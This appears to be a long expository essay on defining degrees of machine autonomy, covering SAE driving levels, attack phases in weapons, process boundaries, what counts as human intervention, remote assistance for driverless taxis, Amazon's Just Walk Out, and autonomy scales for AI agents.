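The first four increases in level change how the system and people share the work, while the last, from Level 4 to Level 5, changes only where and when the system can do it. One scale therefore measures both the degree of autonomy and its scope. A Level 4 car that completes a trip without help is as autonomous on that trip as a Level 5 car would have been, but someone who hears "four out of five" could easily suppose that a person still does some of the driving.

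The older names made this harder to see. In 2021, Level 4 was "High Driving Automation" and Level 5 was "Full Driving Automation", which sounds like a difference in how much the system does. In the September 2026 edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions* (J3016), SAE International describes Level 4 as automated driving "under defined conditions" and Level 5 as automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive". SAE changed the wording to make the differences easier to understand, but warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions. Clear names matter because people who never read the definitions use the levels. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that engineers wrote J3016 for experts, but journalists and the public now use it too.

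The levels also describe the roles that designers intended, so only a record of a trip can show what people did on it. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Some Level 4 cars allow a passenger to take the wheel, and the system remains at Level 4 if one does, but the car was not fully autonomous on that trip because the passenger intervened.

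SAE International applies levels to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, because one car can have several features at different levels. It distinguishes features for a single maneuver, for part of a trip and for a full trip. Suppose a shopper drives to a mall and gets out, and the car parks itself in a nearby garage and later returns to pick her up. The car may be fully autonomous in parking even though she does all the driving between home and the mall.

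### Driverless taxis and Level 5

*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, August 2026) puts the best-known driverless taxis of 2026, those of the American company Waymo, at Level 4 and describes Level 5 as very hard to achieve. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

*Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. But even a perfect record in those four cities would not be evidence of Level 5, because a Level 5 taxi would also have to manage a mountain road in a snowstorm if an ordinary driver could.

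A Level 4 taxi could still be fully autonomous on a particular trip, depending on what people do during it. What remote helpers do counts too. AVSC (2026), an industry safety consortium, calls remote assistance an important support for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

Running a taxi service is a longer process than driving a taxi. SAE International lists the work needed to keep a fleet of driverless vehicles on the road, such as checking that the vehicles are ready, putting them into service, authorizing trips, dealing with the police and making repairs. Software can do some of this work, but a company that relies on human mechanics is not fully autonomous in running a taxi service, even if its cars always drive without human help.

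### The six phases of an attack

Military writers often divide an attack into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Roughly, an army notices a possible target, works out exactly where it is, follows it, chooses how to attack it, attacks, and checks what the attack did. Lundgren and Wood want definitions to name a weapon's autonomous functions because the moral and legal concerns differ from one phase to another.

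They compare two ways of dividing the work. A system might follow a target that a person has already identified, or it might find a target for a person to follow. They consider the first much less fraught. The obvious reason is that finding a target involves judging who or what may be an enemy. If a system wrongly flags a farmer as a fighter, the person who takes over may follow the farmer without catching the mistake. If an officer has already identified an enemy truck, the officer has made that judgment, and the system only has to keep sight of the truck.

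Their ranking is right when the rest of the attack is the same, but later steps can reverse it. An analyst might examine every target that the finding system flags and reject the mistakes, while the tracking system might confuse the truck with a similar one carrying civilians just before a missile arrives, when nobody has time to notice. It therefore matters both what judgment a machine makes and whether anyone can correct it before it does harm.

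Lundgren and Wood add that full autonomy in engaging a target and in assessing the attack raises concerns that other phases do not. They don't explain why at length, but one reason is that nobody can undo a strike, whereas a commander can discard a bad list of targets. Assessment matters because it influences the decision whether to strike again. If the same system identifies an enemy and then assesses the attack, it may repeat its original mistake and report that it hit the right target.

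Anyone judging a weapon needs to know which phases it performs autonomously, not just how many. A machine that only tracks targets and one that only engages them each perform one phase in six, but only the second kills people.

The point at which an attack is taken to begin can matter as much as its phases. *Warfare* (2026), an entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander can turn on and off. While on, it selects and engages any moving object in a certain area. If the process begins once the gun is on, the gun selects every target. If it begins when the commander chooses the area, it includes his decision about who could be shot, because the gun fires at whatever moves there. A critic who looks only at the shorter process may overlook the person who made the most important choice, and a commander who describes only the longer one may overstate his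 control over each shot.

### The objection that the boundary is arbitrary

People may be able to get any answer they like about a machine's autonomy by moving the boundary of the process. A thermostat is fully autonomous in holding a room at 20 °C but not in heating a building, because someone has to choose the temperature, pay for the fuel and service the boiler. Ordinary cruise control is at Level 0 when the process is driving, but it is fully autonomous when the process is holding a car at 60 miles per hour on an empty road.

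If a machine performs even one step without help, someone can define a process that consists of that step alone, and the machine will be fully autonomous in it. Someone else can extend the process to include a person's work, such as building the machine, and the machine will no longer be fully autonomous. A machine that is fully autonomous in a process is also fully autonomous in every part of it, but not necessarily in a larger process that contains it. The objection is that almost every machine is fully autonomous in some process, and no machine is fully autonomous in every process it takes part in.

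Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, would exclude the thermostat in a different way. For him, autonomy is an agent's ability to achieve a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. It has five aspects:

- interpreting what the sensors detect
- keeping an up-to-date model of the surroundings
- choosing among goals
- planning how to achieve them
- adjusting through learning and reasoning

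An autonomous agent has at least one of these abilities. A thermostat has none, because it switches on and off at two fixed temperatures, and a temperature reading needs no interpretation. Sifakis therefore calls it automated but not autonomous.

Requiring these abilities is a sensible way to distinguish simple machines from sophisticated ones, but it does not answer the objection, because the manufacturer still chooses the process. A self-driving car has several of the abilities Sifakis requires, and its manufacturer could still claim that it is fully autonomous at staying in its lane for ten seconds. Sifakis provides for comparing levels of autonomy only between agents that pursue identical goals, so his comparisons also depend on someone first defining the job.

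A better response is to use **the process that people already recognize**. Patients and pharmacists know what filling a prescription is, but they have no everyday name for the work between finding a drug and labeling the package. A manufacturer that claimed full autonomy in that work would have to explain what it meant, and listeners would learn from this that the process was short. Using familiar processes is a good defense against artificial boundaries. It doesn't exclude the thermostat, since people kept rooms warm by tending fires long before thermostats were invented. It can also leave several candidates, because parking a car, driving on a freeway and completing a trip are all familiar processes.

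The boundary could also follow **the unit for which someone is answerable**, which suits a reader interested in liability but is a poor general rule. If the pharmacist must answer for the whole prescription when a patient gets the wrong tablets, the process should run from step 1 to step 10, and the manufacturer cannot shorten it by redrawing a diagram. But responsibilities overlap. The doctor may be answerable for the choice of drug, the pharmacist for supplying it and the manufacturer for a fault in the counter. A new law could also make steps 4 to 8 a separate unit of responsibility, and the machine would then become fully autonomous in the redefined process without doing anything new.

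People can also **fix the boundary before testing**. Suppose the manufacturer claims full autonomy in steps 4 to 8, but during a trial of 1,000 prescriptions the pharmacist has to free a jammed bottle 12 times, always a large one. If the manufacturer then adds "small bottles only" to the conditions, the 12 failures no longer count against the claim. The narrower claim may be true, but the manufacturer chose it to fit the results and should test it in a new trial. Fixing the boundary in advance prevents this kind of change, though a company could still announce a trivial process in advance and pass the test.

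Finally, people can **report several boundaries**. For the pharmacy, the manager might write:

| Process | What people do in it | Fully autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| From the arrival of the prescription to the release of the package (steps 1 to 10) | The pharmacist checks for interactions and checks the package | No |
| From finding the drug to labeling the package (steps 4 to 8) | Nothing | Yes |
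| From the doctor's diagnosis to the patient's first dose | The doctor chooses the drug, the pharmacist does her two checks, and the patient takes a tablet | No |

The table takes a minute to read and shows where the human work is. A salesperson could still quote only the second row, so the first row should describe the process that readers would assume, as it does here. The table can't be complete, because a process can always be extended to include more steps. Two or three rows are usually enough if one of them shows the nearest point where a person gets involved.

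A definition can be useful without a single correct boundary, and none of these replies identifies one. Lundgren and Wood judge definitions by their usefulness, and they observe that definitions of things people make are bound to be arbitrary at some point. A hospital manager who wants to know whether the pharmacy can open at night without a pharmacist needs to consider the process from step 1 to step 10. An engineer who wants to improve the counter needs to consider a much shorter process. Because their purposes differ, neither could reasonably use the other's boundary.

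People do choose the boundary, as the objection says, but they don't also choose how autonomous the machine is within it. Once the manager has settled on steps 1 to 10, it is a fact that the pharmacist checks the package, however the machine is advertised. Calling a thermostat fully autonomous seems absurd only to someone who expects full autonomy to be impressive.

The four replies can be combined into a sensible practice. Whoever makes the claim should start with the process the audience already recognizes, adjust it if the audience has a special concern such as liability, and fix it before any test. They should also report any longer or shorter process that would change the answer.

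### How finely to divide the steps

After fixing where the process begins and ends, the manager still has to choose how finely to divide it into steps. Without moving the boundary, she could treat steps 4 to 8 as one step called "prepare the package", or split step 9 into comparing the label with the prescription, weighing the package and looking at the tablets.

Dividing or merging steps can change the share of steps that the machine performs, but it cannot make a false claim of full autonomy true. If the steps cover the whole process, any intervention by the pharmacist falls within one of them and refutes the claim. The manager could make the claim look true only by leaving the pharmacist's work off the list of steps.

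How the manager divides the process affects how much a reader can learn from the list. If she merges steps 2 and 3 into "verify the prescription", the machine and the pharmacist share a step, and a reader can't tell which of them checks for interactions. If she treats counting 30 tablets as 30 steps, the pharmacist's two checks become hard to find. A useful rule is to start a new step wherever the work passes, or could easily pass, between a person and a machine, and wherever a mistake would have a different kind of consequence.

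Even SAE International's six parts of driving are sometimes too coarse. At Levels 1 and 2, the system does a limited amount of detecting and responding, and the driver does the rest. Specifying exactly what the driver still has to do would require dividing that work further, perhaps into tasks such as keeping a distance from the car ahead and noticing a child about to run into the road.

The first phase of an attack, "find", needs the same treatment. Lundgren and Wood point out that it may include gathering intelligence, assessing it, and flagging people or objects as hostile. One machine might only take photographs, leaving an analyst to decide which people in them to flag as hostile, while another makes that decision itself. Both are autonomous in some part of finding a target.

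## Deciding what counts as human intervention

Before anyone can say that a machine performs every step of a process unaided, they have to decide which human actions count as help. Suppose a pharmacist glances at a package as it moves past her and says nothing. Two observers who agree on the steps of the process can still disagree about whether she helped. One might call the glance a check, while the other might say she did nothing.

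Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, found that some writers require an autonomous machine to work without continuous human involvement, some without direct human involvement, and others without human input. A delivery robot that stops once an hour to ask a person which street to use would meet the first definition and arguably the second, since it does its own steering, but not the third. The process definition is nearly as strict as the third, except that it does not count most of what people do before the process starts and after it ends.

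### What people do before the start

Designing and training a machine shouldn't count as human intervention in a particular task, even though the machine owes all its skills to them. People may have labeled thousands of photographs so that a pharmacy machine could learn to recognize tablets, but they did that work once, for every prescription the machine will ever fill. Similarly, we don't say that a pharmacist had help with a prescription because professors taught her pharmacology.

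Preparation for one particular run should count as intervention when it completes a step of the process. Suppose a technician looks through tomorrow's prescriptions tonight and types in which shelf the machine should go to for each. He finishes before the process starts, but he has already done one of its steps, finding the drugs. If this didn't count, a manufacturer could make any machine look fully autonomous by having people do the hard parts the night before.

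A goal set before the process starts doesn't count as human intervention, just as choosing a destination isn't part of driving. This is true even though setting the goal can matter more than anything the machine does later, and can leave the machine very little to work out, as when a passenger specifies every turn instead of an address. If a passenger changes her mind halfway to the airport and asks for the train station, she has ended one trip and begun another. If she tells the car that the airport entrance is on the other side of the road, she has intervened, because she has helped it finish the same trip.

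Pushing a button to start a vacuum cleaner does not count as human intervention in cleaning the floor, because the push does none of the cleaning. There is a case for counting it, since a vacuum cleaner that runs every Tuesday is more convenient than one that waits for a command. Anyone who cares about that difference can choose a longer process, such as keeping the floor clean for a month, in which deciding when to clean is a step. If the machine stops after each room until someone pushes the button again, those later pushes do count, because the machine needs a person's permission to continue.

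Supplying materials is often the largest job that people still do, and a pharmacy machine can't fill prescriptions from empty shelves. People who don't count it as intervention usually reason that stock on the shelf is an operating condition. This can seem arbitrary, since a technician who changes the label roll at closing time has only prepared the machine, but one who changes it while a package waits for its label has intervened. The distinction is still useful because in the second case someone had to be there at that moment. A manager who wants to know the total work involved should record restocking separately.

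### Answering questions and approving steps

If a machine asks a person whether a scrawled dose is 10 or 100 milligrams and uses the answer in a step, the person has performed part of that step, so the answer counts as human intervention. This is true even if the machine noticed that it was unsure, asked a sensible question and did everything else itself. Similarly, a pharmacist who asks a colleague to read a dose has not read it unaided, even if she was wise to ask.

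Not every fact that originates with people counts as human intervention. A delivery robot that consults a published map relies on the work of surveyors, but they drew the map for general use and took no part in the delivery.

In an approval, a person agrees to work the machine has already done. This should count as human intervention whether the person is careful or careless. A pharmacist who clicks "yes" without looking may add nothing to the quality of the result, but the process still depends on her because the machine can't continue until she clicks. A hospital that finds its approvals are careless has a reason to change them, but it should still record them.

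### Supervision without action

Suppose a technician watches a pharmacy machine on a screen all day, ready to press a stop button, but never presses it. An identical machine fills the same prescriptions with no one watching. It isn't obvious whether the technician's supervision makes the first machine less autonomous.

A person who could have stopped a machine but never did has not intervened in the process, because a claim about a process is about who did the work. A driving examiner may have his own brake pedal, but if he never touches it, the learner has driven the whole route, and he can pass her. The American definition of autonomous weapons follows the same reasoning, since it includes weapons that an operator can override. One objection is that the machine did everything with the person's permission. A province is not self-governing if an emperor can strike down any of its laws, even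 if he never does. This is a good argument about self-government, and it fits the ancient use of "autonomy" for states, but it is about who has authority over the machine.

A better argument is that doing nothing can be a decision. A technician who studies every package and judges that she can leave it alone is thinking just as hard as a pharmacist who approves each one. But if both fall asleep, the pharmacist's machine will stop and the technician's will carry on, because only the approval is required for the process to continue. Scales based on the user's role can separate approvers from observers for the same reason.

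Some arrangements fall between supervision and approval. A machine might announce its next step and wait ten seconds for an objection. This is supervision because the machine would carry on if the technician slept, even though she may be examining every step as closely as an approver would. Some trains stop unless the driver presses a pedal at regular intervals. This is closer to approval because the train won't continue unless the driver acts, even though pressing the pedal does nothing to drive it.

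Supervision without action should not lower the degree of autonomy, but the claim should mention it. A hospital manager who reads "fully autonomous in filling prescriptions, under supervision" can tell that the machine does all the work and that she will have to pay someone to watch it. If the manufacturer reported a lower degree of autonomy instead, she couldn't tell whether the person watched, approved or counted tablets.

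### Taking over and checking afterwards

Almost everyone counts taking over as intervention, because a person then performs a step in place of the machine. The best argument against counting it is that the takeover may have been unnecessary. A nervous passenger might grab the wheel when the car was about to brake anyway. The car was still not fully autonomous on that trip, since she did some of the driving, but her action is poor evidence that the car couldn't have managed without her.

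Inspection afterwards may be the only reason anyone can trust the machine's result. An owner who knows that an inspector will catch mistakes can accept a less accurate machine. But an inspection after the process ends can't change how the machine produced the result, just as a teacher who grades an exam hasn't helped the student write it.

A human check counts as intervention if it comes before the process ends, even if the machine has finished its last step. A pharmacist who samples yesterday's packages to compile statistics has not intervened, because the patients already have their tablets. If packages wait for her check before the hatch opens, she is approving a step. If she telephones a patient and exchanges the wrong tablets for the right ones, the original process failed, and she has carried out a new process to correct the error.

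### Why definitions count only what happens between start and end

Many definitions of autonomy consider only human intervention that happens while the machine is working. Under the American definition, an autonomous weapon works without "further intervention" once someone has activated it, and Lundgren and Wood exclude "contemporaneous" human input. Without such a limit, no machine would count as autonomous, because people had a part in everything a machine does if we look back far enough. The limit also makes autonomy easier to observe, since an observer can watch a process from start to finish but would have trouble tracing everyone who ever contributed to the machine. It also matches the practical question of whether someone has to be available while the machine works.

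Defining autonomy relative to a bounded process leaves out a good deal of labor. Two pharmacy machines could be equally autonomous even if one needed a single mechanic and the other needed fifty people to label its video every night. Someone studying employment, or wondering whether a machine is worth its price, needs to count those people too.

The limit also means that one action can count as intervention in one run and not in another. Motional, which develops driverless cars, wrote to a US senator in 2026 that routes its staff had reviewed can become training data, so that its cars need less help later. A person who approves a route around a parked truck has intervened in that trip. If a car learns from her decision and passes a similar truck next month, her approval is part of the car's training and does not count as intervention in the later trip.

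### Being able to do without people, and doing without them

People may help a machine every time even though it could work without them. Some hospitals, for example, might require a pharmacist to approve every package, including those from a machine that has never made a mistake. Conversely, a machine that would stop at a single illegible prescription might fill a hundred easy ones unaided on a quiet day.

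The argument for defining autonomy by ability is that practice depends on things outside the machine, such as the law, the owner's caution and luck. Under a definition based on practice, the same machine would become more autonomous if the hospital dropped its rule, even though its software hadn't changed. An engineer choosing between two designs would rather know what each can do.

The argument for defining autonomy by practice rather than ability is that people can observe practice. They have to infer ability, and the company making the inference usually has a product to sell. Pittman points out that designers can specify a level of autonomy during development, but that the system may operate below or above that level in use. A manager planning a night shift also gains little from knowing what a machine could do under different rules.

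It is best to choose verbs that distinguish what a machine did from what it can do. "The machine filled these 1,000 prescriptions without intervention" describes what happened. "The machine can fill prescriptions without intervention" is a prediction that it would perform every step, throughout its operating conditions, if people left it alone. A record full of human approvals doesn't refute that prediction, because the machine may not have needed them, but it is only weak evidence for it.

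### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ staff who assist the vehicles remotely. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they do this, and all seven answered by the end of March. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The table shows what each company wrote about its staff.

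| Company | What remote staff normally do | Whether they can drive the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer a car's request with information or a suggested path | No, but a special team can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. It has done so only in training. |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, or send commands such as a short nudge forward | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
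| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and, on request, assess a scene or suggest a path | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | No |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | No |
| Aurora | Give information or advice on request | No |

Waymo's letter gives the most detail. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software assigns to an assistant with the right certification. The car remains in control while it waits, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before anyone answers. Otherwise the assistant replies within seconds, the car accepts or rejects the advice, and the assistant becomes available to other cars. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. Waymo says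 its assistants don't watch cars continuously, whereas Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. Not all of those cars are on the road at once, and Waymo declined to give the ratio for those that are. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so there is roughly less than two minutes of an assistant's time per trip. That is too little for assistants to be driving all the cars remotely, but if an exchange lasts only seconds, an average trip could still include several.

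According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Markey's office that sharply criticizes the industry, none of the companies would say how often their staff help. The report argues that this hides the vehicles' "true level of autonomy." Waymo replied in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material to how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most of them without an answer from staff, and that detailed figures are trade secrets. Waymo is right that an unanswered request isn't an intervention. But it also withheld a far more informative figure that Markey had requested, the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan.

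The companies stress that the vehicle always decides whether to follow advice, but the advice can still affect how it drives. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

The companies also say their vehicles are safe without remote help. For example, if nobody responds to a help request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck should make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. This ability is important, but it doesn't show that the truck can finish its trip without people, because a truck parked beside the freeway has not delivered its load.

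Waymo calls its cars "fully autonomous" because the software does all the real-time driving. Under SAE International's standard, remote advice isn't driving, so a Level 4 car that receives it remains at Level 4. But if the process is the whole trip, any advice that the car uses to complete a step is an intervention. Probably only some Waymo trips are fully autonomous in this sense, and outsiders can't calculate the proportion from the company's published letter.

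### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and other sensors to work out what shoppers take from the shelves, so they can leave without going through a checkout. Amazon sends them a receipt later. The dispute about the system was over how many people helped produce those receipts.

In 2023, Theo Wayt of The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system as of mid-2022. Their jobs included labeling images and video to train it and double-checking some transactions. Retail Insight Network quotes his figure of about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50. The story attracted little notice until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove the system from its American grocery stores. Some people then claimed that workers in India had been watching shoppers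 live.

Amazon called that claim "untrue" in a statement quoted in *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller account to Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. He said that people labeled videos to train the software and reviewed a small sample of visits before the receipt went out, mostly those where the software's confidence was low. Kumar would not say what percentage of receipts needed review, but he denied that it had ever been 700 in 1,000. He thought that figure sounded high and probably combined labeling and review. He said that staff had labeled a large share of early visits to the bigger stores, but not while the system was producing the receipts.

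The two accounts agree that people both labeled video and checked transactions, but they disagree about how much of each people did. If all 700 reviews were checks made before the receipt went out, each of a different sale, the system completed only 30% of sales unaided. If they were all labeling for later training, none of them counts against the system's autonomy. Wayt's figure doesn't separate the two kinds of review, and Kumar offered no alternative figure.

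A reviewer can watch a recording after the shopper has gone home and still decide what goes on the receipt, so Amazon's denial that anyone watched live is irrelevant. The system was therefore not fully autonomous in every sale, even by Kumar's own account. Amazon could reply that the process ends when the shopper walks out, but most people would say a sale isn't complete until the amount to charge has been settled.

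Parrish (2026), in *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI*, reported that Amazon was closing its Go and Fresh stores, where it had used the technology. According to Storyboard18's *Amazon to shut Go and Fresh stores*, Amazon will keep offering the system to other businesses, such as concession stands in stadiums. A business considering the system should ask how many receipts are delayed until a person reviews them.

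### A thousand prescriptions

Suppose that the pharmacy from earlier buys a newer machine, which can perform all ten steps itself and also accepts scans of handwritten prescriptions. Over some weeks it handles 1,000 prescriptions. It holds 20 of them until a pharmacist approves them. For another 30, it can't make out the handwriting, and someone in a distant office reads the scan and types in the words. A technician clears a jam during 5 more. No prescription needs more than one kind of help, so people help with 55 in total, and the machine completes the rest unaided:

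(1,000 − 20 − 30 − 5) / 1,000 = 945 / 1,000 = 94.5%

The manufacturer might prefer to count less.

| What counts as intervention | Prescriptions with help | Share completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, remote reading and clearing jams | 55 | 94.5% |
| Approvals and clearing jams | 25 | 97.5% |
| Clearing jams only | 5 | 99.5% |

The right figure for practice is 94.5%. The manufacturer could defend 97.5% by saying that the distant reader only supplies information and the machine still fills the prescription. This is the taxi companies' argument, and it fails for the same reason. Filling a prescription requires reading it first, and in 30 cases a person did the reading. To defend 99.5%, the manufacturer could add that the pharmacist approved all 20 packages unchanged. That would be good evidence that the machine could have managed without her, but it still waited for her approval.

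At 200 prescriptions a day, the pharmacy should expect about 11 interventions by the widest count and one by the narrowest, even though the percentages look close together. A manager who read "99.5%" might send the staff home, leaving about 11 patients a day waiting for their drugs.

The manufacturer can honestly leave out the handwriting by excluding illegible prescriptions from the operating conditions. With those excluded, the machine completed 945 of 970 prescriptions unaided, or 97.4%. This is almost the same as before, but now the buyer knows the machine can't read bad handwriting. The manufacturer should still confirm the narrower claim in a new trial.

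The result also depends on the unit counted. Pittman describes a measure that Meakin proposed in 2021, which is the number of changes in the machine's environment minus the number of times a supervisor interacted with the machine, divided by the number of changes. With one change per prescription, this again gives 94.5%. But if each of the ten steps is a change, there are 10,000 changes and still only 55 interactions, so the result is 99.45%. Meakin's measure also counts a prescription that needs help twice as two interactions, whereas the share of prescriptions completed unaided counts it only once. If the five jams had happened to prescriptions that the pharmacist also had to approve, people would have helped with 50 prescriptions instead of 55, and the machine would have completed 95% unaided.

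## Assigning a degree of autonomy

After settling what counts as intervention, an observer can go through each step of a process and record whether a person performed, approved or corrected it, or left it alone. That record is too long for most purposes. A buyer comparing two machines or a lawmaker setting a threshold wants a level or a number.

The two ends of the range, full autonomy and a process in which people perform every step, are easy to define. Degrees in between are harder to assign because a machine can fall short of full autonomy in many ways. If a process has ten steps, each of which either needs a person or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Any scale with five or ten ranks must give many of these patterns the same rank.

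### Ordered levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale in a 1978 report on how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles. Pittman calls it the foundation of the later ten-level scales.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. |
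| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. |
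| 8 | The same, but it tells the person only if asked. |
| 9 | The same, but it tells the person only if it decides the person should know. |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone. |

Only some of these levels differ in how much a person does. Levels 5 and 6 do, because a machine at Level 5 waits for approval, while a machine at Level 6 carries on unless someone stops it. From Level 7 to Level 9 the computer does the whole job, and only its reporting changes. A pharmacy machine that prints a list of every package it fills would rank below an identical machine that prints the list only on request. Reports matter a great deal to a supervisor, but receiving one isn't intervening in the job. At Level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job, and that decision belongs to a longer process.

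*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) offers a shorter scale of the same kind. An information system describes the situation to its user, a recommender suggests what to do, and an assistant acts once the user confirms each action. A supervised autonomous system acts while the user watches and may step in, and a fully autonomous system needs only to be given the task. Molina defines these levels relative to a task and treats the range of conditions in which the system works as a separate dimension. This avoids the difficulty with the levels for cars, where the top step changes the conditions and not the division of work. But the top two levels describe the same performance if the supervisor never steps in.

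A single level for a whole system also reveals little about which part of the work people still do. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four stages separately: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. For example, a program that helps a pharmacist check for drug interactions might collect the patient's records and flag dangerous pairs without help, leave the decision to the pharmacist, and then block or release the prescription as she chooses. Its grades would be high, high, low and high. Sheridan and his colleagues used such profiles to give advice, such as that designers should be more cautious about automating decisions when a mistake would have serious consequences. The method can produce a long list of grades, with 40 for the ten pharmacy steps if all four stages are graded in each.

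Railways get by with four grades, above a grade 0 for trains with no automation:

- **Grade 1.** A driver starts and stops the train, works the doors and handles emergencies, while a protection system guards against mistakes such as missing a signal.
- **Grade 2.** The train runs from station to station by itself, but a driver in the cab closes the doors, watches the track and handles emergencies. London's Victoria line works this way.
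- **Grade 3.** There is no driver, but an attendant on board works the doors and drives the train in an emergency, as on London's Docklands Light Railway.
- **Grade 4.** The train needs no staff on board, as on the Dubai Metro.

These grades are informative because running a train has few steps and railways have mostly handed them to machines in the same order. Anyone who knows that a line is at grade 3 can work out nearly everything the attendant does. The grades don't fit when a railway departs from the usual order. On Japan's Kashii Line, an attendant who is not a driver sits in the cab, watches for obstacles and makes emergency stops. This is more than a grade 3 attendant normally does but less than a driver does, so the Japanese call it grade 2.5. Trains on the Amsterdam Metro have drivers along the route but can reverse at the end of the line without one, so they are labelled "2+".

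The same condition applies to any set of levels. A level can replace the whole record if each higher level includes every step that machines perform at the level below, plus at least one more. With ten steps, such a set has at most 11 levels, so it covers at most 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of machine-performed steps. A machine with any other combination gets either no level or one that misdescribes it.

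Surgery is much less regular than running trains. In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. At Level 0 the surgeon controls every movement, and at Level 1 the robot guides or steadies the surgeon's hand. At Level 2 the robot performs a task by itself, such as sewing a row of stitches where the surgeon has indicated. At Level 3 it proposes plans, and the surgeon selects or approves one. At Level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at Level 5 it performs a whole operation without human help.

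In the middle of this scale, a robot's level depends on what it decides as well as how much help it needs. Suppose one robot sews perfectly along any line a surgeon marks, and another drafts a plan for the whole operation but often needs the surgeon to correct its stitches. The planner belongs at Level 3 and the sewing robot at Level 2, although the surgeon may spend more time helping the planner. A hospital that buys a higher-level robot to free its surgeons may therefore not save them any time.

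### Two scales for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a user. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects several scales of autonomy for such programs. One, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025), is based on which tasks the agent can perform, while another, by Kevin Feng and colleagues (2025), is based on what role is left for the user.

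| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: tasks performed | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single automated task, with everything else under direct oversight | Operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent when needed |
| 2 | A range of tasks, while a person stays ready to take control | Collaborator, who shares the work with an agent that can handle longer jobs |
| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Consultant, while the agent takes the initiative in planning and acting |
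| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Approver, who is needed only when the agent meets a problem it cannot solve |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight or control | Observer, who can read the agent's logs but cannot change what it does |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and Feng and colleagues' scale can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose one program only translates contracts from French into English, and does so without any help. Another program, an office assistant, can book travel, write letters, pay bills and do many other jobs, but it waits for its user to approve each action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording puts the translator at Level 1, because it performs a single task, and the assistant at about Level 2. Feng and colleagues' scale puts the assistant at Level 1, because it does nothing until the user approves, and the translator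 much nearer the top.

The disagreement arises because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's first three levels go from one task to a range of tasks to most tasks. If these are separate jobs, such as translating and paying bills, an agent can move up the scale by learning new jobs, even if it needs as much help as before with the old ones. That is an increase in generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade on a separate scale.

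In the scale's defense, it was adapted from the levels of automation for cars, where the "tasks" are parts of a single job, such as steering and watching the road. If "tasks" were read the same way here, the levels would measure how much of one process the agent performs, and the translator would score highly in translation. But an office assistant has no single job like driving a car, so "most tasks" would have no definite meaning until someone named a process. Without one, the phrase is naturally read as being about generality.

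Feng and colleagues argue, rightly, that a designer can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, so tests of capability alone can't measure autonomy. Their scale is closer to measuring independence in a process, but it also measures other things. Its higher levels require an agent to plan over long periods, which the translator doesn't do. At the observer level, the user has neither the need nor the power to interfere, but an agent is just as independent if its user could stop it and doesn't. The scale also considers only the user's involvement, and an agent whose user merely observes may still be getting help from the developer's staff.

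The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a simpler scale that Lassiter and Bent also describe. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are systems that only recommend, systems that wait for approval, systems that act unless a person stops them, and systems that act with no human involvement. Like Molina's, this scale ranks a machine lower because someone is watching it.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

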